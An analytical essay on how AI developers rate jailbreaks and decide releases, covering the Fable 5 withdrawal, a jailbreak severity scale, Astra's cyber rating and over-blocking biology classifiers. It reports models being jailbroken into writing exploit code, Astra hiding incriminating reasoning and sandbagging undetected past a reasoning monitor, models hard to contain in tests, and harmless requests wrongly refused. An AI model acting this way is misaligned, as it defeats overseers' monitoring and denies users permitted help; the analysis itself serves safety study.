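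That yearly check doesn't cover whether Anthropic chose the right threats. The policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. Otherwise, Anthropic can invite reviewers to challenge its priorities, and a trust that helps oversee the company can demand a review. But an outsider who thinks fraud or cyberattacks deserve a threshold has no formal way to insist on one.

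## How is the seriousness of a single finding judged?

A developer that has ranked its threats still has to decide what to do when somebody reports a new jailbreak. It can note the report, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and a government may disagree with its choice. In June 2026, Anthropic thought a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, was minor. The US government treated it as a threat to national security, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

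### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company still warned at launch that somebody would probably find one eventually.

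Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users" after US government*). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials, and so did at least five other companies.

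Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, the government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night.

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

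Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. More reassuringly, Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, and users complained about this within days, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

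### What had Amazon found?

The government has said little publicly about its reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models for malicious use, but its letter to Anthropic gave no details. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a similar threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident" and said it could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access.

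These officials seem to have been worried mainly about what someone could do with the model after getting past its safeguards. Amazon had got past some of the safeguards within two days of the launch, so it was reasonable to ask what a determined attacker might be able to do in a month.

Anthropic looked instead at what the jailbreak had produced. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable. Anthropic had already said that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

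Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the model had given the kind of help it was meant to give defenders, who will need such help to keep up with attackers.

Other experts are more worried about jailbreaks of this kind. The AI Frontiers article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that even a limited jailbreak is dangerous if it targets a high-risk subject. It points out that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, but it does not show that Amazon's technique would have helped them. The people who defended the directive itself to Axios did so anonymously.

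Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers very little, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced. A model may identify a known flaw because its training data described it, so several models could do equally well on known flaws and very differently on new ones. Trying the same technique on unpublished flaws would be a better test.

The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called it ironic that Anthropic had spent months warning about what Mythos-class models could do and now had to argue that older models could do the same. The two claims are compatible, because a jailbreak can get past one safeguard without giving access to a model's most dangerous abilities. But after those warnings, Anthropic should have expected officials to take any gap in the safeguards seriously.

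Later testing supported Anthropic's view that the safeguards were strong. In July, FAR.AI tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks and measured how much reliable success would cost an attacker. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so the result doesn't show how the June version would have done.

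### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Fable 5's classifiers block many harmless requests by design, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A school could do the same by having its AI tutor refuse to write essay outlines as well as essays. The school may not mind outlines much, but a filter that blocks them is less likely to let an essay through.

A pupil who gets an outline out of this tutor has got past the filter without getting anything the school really wanted to stop. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and classes Amazon's finding as one. A pupil who finds a wording that works only for an essay on *Macbeth* has a narrow harmful jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would work for essays on any subject and for other forbidden work.

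Experts define "universal" somewhat differently. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, uses the word when the same added text gets forbidden answers to many requests, possibly in unrelated subjects. Anthropic's June statement used it for a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. A jailbreak that worked on every kind of hacking request but no biology request would be universal by Anthropic's definition but might not be by a stricter one. Anthropic and its partners have been working on a standard definition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Until developers share a definition, a report of "no universal jailbreak" can mean different things at different companies.

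The claim also depends on how long people looked. About a year before the Fable dispute, Anthropic invited the public to attack an earlier set of defences. The Decoder reports that participants found a universal jailbreak within five days, after roughly 3,700 hours of combined work. Fable 5's defences were newer and probably better, but they could still have a universal jailbreak that "thousands of hours" of testing didn't find.

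Jailbreaks may be impossible to eliminate. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't imply that the remaining jailbreaks are easy to find or that they give attackers anything important. Developers can still make jailbreaks rarer, narrower and harder to carry out, but they also need a way to decide which ones require an urgent response.

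### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic outlined such a method when it announced Fable 5's return, and published a fuller draft within days. It developed the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme to give trusted organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

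Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. It scores highest if the model performs like an expert or greatly speeds up real experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses the results. It scores lower if the model produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.
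- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill somebody needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept secret gets zero.

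The assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because the model found a critical new flaw in widely used software, because nobody can fix the weakness soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessors rate the jailbreak CJS-0 and end the assessment. One of Anthropic's CJS-0 examples is a harmless demonstration of a common website flaw, taken from ordinary tutorials. One of its CJS-4 examples is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

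### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, software that many programs use to record their activity. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, researchers discovered it in November 2021, when it affected an estimated 10% of all digital assets. Attackers could use it to steal data or install ransomware, among other things.

Anthropic imagines somebody jailbreaking a model in December 2021 and getting it to find Log4Shell. It assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something new and valuable, and the scale rates it as more severe. If somebody gets a model to find the same flaw today, the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

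This makes sense if the goal is to decide how urgently to fix the model's safeguards. A developer that rushed to stop its model from finding Log4Shell today would protect almost nobody, and might hinder people checking old computers for it.

But capability gain can fall to zero for two different reasons. With Log4Shell, defenders caught up, because the maker released a patch in December 2021 and scanners now show which computers still need it. Suppose instead that three rival models learn to find serious flaws that nobody has patched. A jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a fourth model would also score close to zero, even though the public is in more danger. A lower score means that fixing this particular jailbreak would achieve less, not that the world has become safer. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to a single finding.

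### Can four scores be added?

Adding the scores is more sensible than it may first appear. A jailbreak's expected harm depends on how much damage it allows multiplied by how likely someone is to use it. If each extra point on any measure multiplied the danger by the same factor *k*, then for scores *g*, *b*, *e* and *d*:

danger ∝ *k*ᵍ × *k*ᵇ × *k*ᵉ × *k*ᵈ = *k*^(*g* + *b* + *e* + *d*)

Adding the scores would then mean multiplying the four parts of the risk, which fits Anthropic's intention that each level be several times as serious as the last.

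Total scores can mislead because one point may not be worth the same on every measure. Suppose all four measures run from 0 to 4. Jailbreak A gives experts a powerful new ability, but few people could find it or use it, so it scores 4, 2, 1 and 1. Jailbreak B is barely better than existing tools, but it is easy to find and use, so it scores 1, 1, 3 and 3. Both total 8. If each point of capability gain triples the danger and each point on the other measures only doubles it, A is more than three times as dangerous as B. Nobody has measured these factors, so it is unclear how often the totals mislead in this way.

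Under Anthropic's rule, assessors could raise A's level if they recognised it as the worse of the two, but they could not lower B's if it had scored too high. This bias is reasonable for a safety scale, although a developer that treats too many findings as urgent will have less time for the findings that really are urgent.

The zero rule makes the choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain especially important. On these invented scales, a public, easy and very broad jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain totals 13 out of 16. If an assessor changes that 1 to a 0, the jailbreak's rating drops straight to CJS-0.

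Even with the scale, Anthropic and the government could therefore have had much the same argument about Amazon's finding. On Anthropic's account, the capability gain was presumably zero. Anthropic had also told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple. If the officials had scored the capability gain at 1, that simplicity would have counted against Anthropic by adding points for ease of weaponisation, even though it may have sounded reassuring.

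### Who chooses the comparison?

How much capability a model adds depends on which tools the assessor compares it with. Anthropic suggests comparing it with scanners, public hacking software and similar resources that anyone can get, but people can disagree about what counts as "widely available". The AI model Kimi is easy to get, but a closed model that monitors its users and bans suspicious accounts may be much less useful to a criminal.

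Five of the eight models Anthropic named in its comparison for the Amazon report were its own. If a company's older models count as existing tools, each model it releases makes later jailbreaks look less serious. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, so Anthropic's case didn't rest only on its own models. But a company could easily choose its comparisons less fairly, and outsiders would have trouble noticing unless it published the list.

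A developer that grades its own jailbreaks also has a reason to grade them low. The rule against lowering the final level doesn't prevent this, because the developer can give low scores at the start. AI Frontiers complains that AI companies already dispute the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report and decide alone how quickly to fix them. Government officials, in contrast, have reason to be too cautious, because they may be blamed for an attack if they underrate a jailbreak, even though overrating one may inconvenience millions of people.

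It would help if someone outside both the company and the government scored the most serious findings. They could publish the four scores and the tools they used for comparison without publishing the jailbreak. If two assessors worked separately, the difference between their scores would also show how reliable the scale was.

The scale has attracted some interest beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks in November 2026. It rates them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which overlap heavily with Anthropic's measures. A shared scale would make ratings easier to compare, but the industry would still be grading itself, because the Forum's members are AI developers.

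Resilient Cyber would prefer a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers. OWASP is working on AIVSS, a broader system for scoring AI weaknesses. Its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, NIST and the National Security Agency. The article's author is also a founding member, so he isn't neutral, but he is surely right that separate scales at every company would cause confusion.

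### What software security has learned

Anthropic's scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS measures the damage a flaw could do on a computer that still has it, while Anthropic's scale measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. The Log4Shell flaw scores 10 on CVSS, but a jailbreak that got a model to find it today would score zero on Anthropic's scale because it would add nothing to those abilities.

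Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, and it has given software makers, customers and regulators a common way to describe how severe a flaw is. It has been less useful for deciding what to fix first, because a flaw can get a high score even if nobody is exploiting it and the affected computer isn't connected to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research suggesting that using CVSS scores alone to choose which flaws to fix is no better than choosing at random.

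Other systems fill some of the gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It reportedly gives organisations the same protection as CVSS for about an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency has stopped using CVSS scores to set deadlines for federal repairs and now uses SSVC, which takes more account of circumstances.

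Anthropic's scale avoids part of this problem because two of its measures concern how soon attackers could use a jailbreak. But none of the four takes into account whether anyone is already using it. Anthropic says it would respond immediately to the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. A developer would want to act well before that, and evidence of a first, failed attack should probably be enough to raise the severity level.

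The scale also leaves out what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same jailbreak might make a shop's chatbot say something embarrassing, or make an AI agent with access to a company's servers shut them down. The developer often can't see these connections, so its customers would have to adjust the score themselves, which most organisations never did with CVSS.

### Would the scale work for biology?

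Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks, and its most important measure is hard to apply to biology. To check whether other models could match Amazon's results, Anthropic only had to run them and see whether they found the same flaws. Checking biological advice can take weeks in a laboratory, and getting the same dangerous advice from several models would create more records of it.

The scale also gives most weight to help that is useful to experts. In biology, however, developers worry at least as much about a model that lets someone with basic training do what previously took a specialist. A jailbreak that gave a novice such help might score low because experts already knew the information.

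A biology scale would also have to define breadth differently. A hacker with a broad jailbreak can attack many targets, whereas someone making a biological weapon needs help with many steps of one project. A jailbreak that covered every step for a single pathogen would be narrow in subject but extremely dangerous. Anthropic's draft mentions that a broader technique is more likely to cover all the steps of a harmful task, but a biology scale would have to make that coverage the main measure of breadth.

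Defenders can also respond faster in software than in biology. When a jailbroken model finds a software flaw, the maker can often fix it within days and send the fix to everybody. The human body can't be patched this way, and vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute. The moving baseline is therefore less reassuring in biology, where a method can become common knowledge long before anyone has a defence against it.

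Biological attackers face more obstacles outside the computer than hackers do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, another American think tank, asks evaluators to consider which human steps and physical constraints remain after a model has helped, and whether the same ability also strengthens defence. Anthropic's four measures don't directly cover either question. A hacker may need little more than a computer and a target, so leaving out physical constraints makes a cyber scale only slightly less accurate. In biology, an assessor who left them out could badly overrate a jailbreak that gave perfect instructions to someone with no laboratory.

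## How do findings change a release?

A developer can use a severity score to decide how urgently to fix one weakness in its safeguards. To decide whether to release the model, it has to weigh everything the testers found, including abilities that the safeguards are meant to keep users from accessing.

### From a result to a decision

Suppose the school promised parents that it would add an essay filter before any pupil used the AI tutor if the tutor could write a passable essay. A teacher tests the tutor without safeguards and finds that it can. The school checks this result against its promise, installs the filter and asks the teacher to try to get past it. The headteacher can then give the tutor to everyone, give it only to older pupils, wait for a better filter, or decide not to use it.

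AI developers generally compare the results with a capability threshold, choose safeguards, test the model again with the safeguards on, and then decide whether to release it. At OpenAI, staff write an internal report on the safeguards, including details that could help an attacker. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to make a recommendation, and company leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough for a public launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings and ask colleagues for comments. The Responsible Scaling Officer then determines how the new model changes the company's overall risk assessment. Outside testers supply evidence to both companies but don't make the decisions.

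### Claude Opus 4: protections before proof

In 2025, Anthropic's policy linked its capability thresholds to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had to move a model up a level if the model reached a threshold, or if it had not yet established that the model was far enough below one. All its models were at level 2 until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 at level 3. It did so because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold for weapons. It kept Claude Sonnet 4 at level 2.

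The new protections were narrow. Anthropic wanted to stop people from getting help with a whole CBRN weapons project, so it aimed its classifiers at long chains of dangerous advice. It did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up, or to stop every narrow jailbreak.

Level 3 also included more than 100 security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and a thief could copy only 10 megabits a second, the theft would take more than nine days, which would give the security team time to notice.

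Anthropic's decision to apply AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 was fairly easy. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had not needed them, but Anthropic had started work on them because it thought its next models might. The classifiers covered so little that few customers would run into them, and the company could relax the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Caution has much greater downsides when many customers want to use the dangerous ability.

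### Claude Mythos Preview: selected defenders only

Early results from training Claude Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. Tests then showed that it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

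On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not sell the model to the general public. It gave about 50 partners in Project Glasswing access so they could search their own software for flaws. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing*). The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction was necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

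The head start was short, because Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against cyber misuse, nine weeks after the announcement. The partners had still found thousands of flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first, but users are protected from a flaw only once the software's maker fixes it and they install the fix.

According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a finding when no rule required it to. But it could also have sold the model to everyone without breaking any policy rule on cyberattacks.

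### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

Under OpenAI's cyber threshold, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, it paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. But it had already decided to release the model eventually, with only the timing and safeguards still undecided, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

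OpenAI's experts then gave Astra real software to attack in a laboratory. They could step in for safety but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a web browser, though the experts found that this version lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra took another 12 hours to break into that version. It also found a way to take full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

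The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, though it could have used that result to argue for a lower rating. The Critical rating seems right, because the failed attacks in Irregular's tests don't cancel out successful ones on a browser and an operating system that many people use.

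OpenAI also tested whether its new safeguards worked. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because the attacking models wrote the prompts to beat earlier OpenAI models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise the attacks. About one jailbreak in twelve still worked on the model alone, so OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring.

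With those added, OpenAI's automated red-teamers found some new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company strengthened its defences against them. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that was serious by OpenAI's criteria. They had better access than ordinary users because OpenAI told them which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but kept its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. The launch came a few weeks late, partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026).

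### Did later tests support the rating?

On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its fastest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, 2026, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*). The original Astra succeeded 11 times, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*).

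These results fit the rating well. The task closely resembled the second ability in OpenAI's definition, and Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, could not do it. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so a real company might be harder to attack. Those advantages presumably helped Sol too, so they don't explain why only the Astra models succeeded. The institute had turned off the safeguards, so the tests can't show what an ordinary customer could do.

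*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. By then, the original Astra had been on sale for almost three months.

### Fable 5 and the cost of blocking too much

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose to block harmless questions too so that people in other fields could use the model sooner.

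Legitimate questions are hard to tell from malicious ones because legitimate research can look dangerous. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An attacker can also describe a weapons project as medical research.

To narrow the blocks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The update on 7 August cut biology interventions by about 85% in the company's tests. People could now use Fable 5 to help them understand symptoms or laboratory results, and doctors could use it for more clinical work. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model was not yet useful for professional biology research or drug development.

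Invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff in a change like this. Suppose users ask a million biology questions, of which ten come from people planning serious harm. A very broad classifier blocks all ten, along with 900,000 harmless questions. A narrower one cuts the number of harmless questions blocked by 85%, to 135,000, but misses one of the ten dangerous questions. The change therefore lets through 765,000 more harmless questions and one dangerous one.

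Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the person asking the dangerous question gains. One answer may be of little use if an attacker needs dozens, but if the attacker can reliably get past the narrower classifier, the harm could be enormous. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would still generally block harmful questions. Its announcement gave no figure for how many the classifier missed before or after the update, so readers who know how much the update helped customers still can't tell how much risk it added, if any.

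Wrongful blocks also vary in how much they harm users. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a question, Claude Opus 5, an older model, answers it instead. A student who asks how vaccines work loses almost nothing, because Opus 5 can explain that well, but a drug developer who needs Fable 5's more advanced abilities loses the main reason for using it. A count of blocked questions does not measure this difference.

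Testers also found a trade-off in Astra's biology safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, reported that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. The extra protection probably justifies blocking more harmless requests about the most dangerous biology, but that would be harder to defend for homework questions.

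### Who gets trusted access?

Developers try to reduce these drawbacks by giving vetted users a version with looser safeguards. OpenAI does this for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Security workers often need to write a small exploit to show that a flaw is real and should be prioritised. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The programme keeps some limits, and Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

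A defender outside the programme is therefore at a disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledges that its limits will stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme were among the first to get the advanced functions. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders could not check whether it had favoured large customers over, say, hospitals or the volunteers who maintain free software.

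OpenAI has since widened access in stages. Individuals can now apply to the cyber programme by verifying their identity, and must turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue. In November the company launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations, so independent scientists cannot apply. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for professionals in the field.

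Each new member also brings some risk, since a criminal could steal the account of somebody the developer trusts. If each organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of its access, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after its June expansion. Developers can reduce this risk by monitoring trusted users too, as OpenAI does, but if they admit everyone who deserves access, the risk will still be higher than it was with a few partners.

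The fairest approach would probably be to publish the criteria, decide applications within a fixed time and let people appeal. It would also make sense to prioritize defenders whose failure would hurt the most people, even if they are poor customers.

### Do thresholds bind?

A threshold binds a developer if it makes the company do something it would otherwise have avoided. Astra is the best example among these cases. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, even for internal use, and the company accepted delays and extra costs to build them. But OpenAI itself judged whether those safeguards were good enough.

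Developers can also rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns models that can "significantly help" certain attackers. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already met this wording if read very literally, because they made people more productive in general. Anthropic had meant much greater help, such as continuous access to a world-leading expert. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold and said it would probably revise the wording.

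Anthropic's interpretation of significant help is reasonable, since a threshold that a model crosses by tidying up a scientist's notes would be useless. But the company should have explained it before it had a result to judge. If a school promised to act once its AI tutor could write "a good essay", then said after seeing a B-grade essay that "good" had always meant an A, parents would want to know why it hadn't said so earlier.

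A bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the rules that had governed Opus 4. It no longer attaches a fixed level of protection to each threshold. It must still report whether a model has crossed one, but it puts more weight on its overall judgement of the risk. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's capacity to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). California's SB 53 can hold a developer to its published framework, although the developer still writes that framework itself.

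Some findings have no threshold that triggers a required response. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal anything incriminating there. It could also avoid detection when testers told it to do badly on purpose. OpenAI tracks deliberate underperformance only as a research category, so this finding didn't require a response. The company released Astra anyway, partly because the model had broken safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. But one of Astra's safeguards is a monitor that reads its written reasoning, so the finding weakened part of the case for release.

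### Commercial pressure and short deadlines

Developers lose money when they delay releasing a finished model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to reassure governments about safety. In the week OpenAI announced Astra's rating, Anthropic released an update to Fable that addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and too many refusals.

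Refusing legitimate requests hurts people as well as sales, so reducing refusals doesn't prove that a company has put profit first. But customers complain about refusals, while an attacker who gets help from the model can keep quiet about it, so a company that listens only to complaints will gradually loosen its safeguards too far.

Companies also worry that a competitor will benefit if they hold back. Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). Earlier in the year, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused a request on safety grounds. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department (Axios, 2026, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*).

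OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing its Critical rating, but it had been strengthening the safeguards for nearly four weeks, since it first said it couldn't rule out that rating. The short gap was mainly a problem for outsiders, because OpenAI published the full system card on launch day and independent experts had no chance to examine its evidence and object before customers got the model. Six days later, OpenAI revised the card to explain more fully that a lack of observed failures didn't prove the model would behave reliably elsewhere. It should have made that warning clear before the launch, when it could still have affected the decision.

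It would help if developers published their main results and planned safeguards two weeks before releasing any model at their highest danger level, and answered serious objections before the launch. Two weeks is short compared with the time needed to train a frontier model, and a company that found a dangerous ability early could do much of the work in advance.

### Danger before the release decision

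A decision about release comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced who else could use it. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was never meant for release.

Both companies now make some decisions earlier. Besides its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve its security. OpenAI requires its Astra models to pass behaviour tests before staff can use them widely as coding agents, and it restricts their use at first. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused, after meeting its new safety and security requirements. These checks can protect outsiders as well as customers, but the developer again decides when it has passed them.

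When OpenAI paused training that August, Anthropic did not, saying its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Three weeks later, Anthropic concluded that its own models had also behaved recklessly in tests, which makes its earlier confidence look premature.

### Should the strongest models stay inside?

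In November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The report's more than two dozen sources said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

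Two dozen sources can't show how many employees hold these views, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But some of the sources had direct knowledge of what releasing the models could mean, so their doubts deserve more weight than those of outsiders who have seen only a system card.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. In these replies, neither company named a test result that would stop a release.

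Employees and researchers were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In August it had described Model 2, a system its staff used heavily for coding and other work. It had no plans to release Model 2, though it said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

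Keeping a model inside the company would stop customers from misusing it, but someone could still steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could attack outsiders during a test. The public might also learn less about the danger, because developers publish most of their test results when they launch a model and may never publish a system card for one they don't launch.
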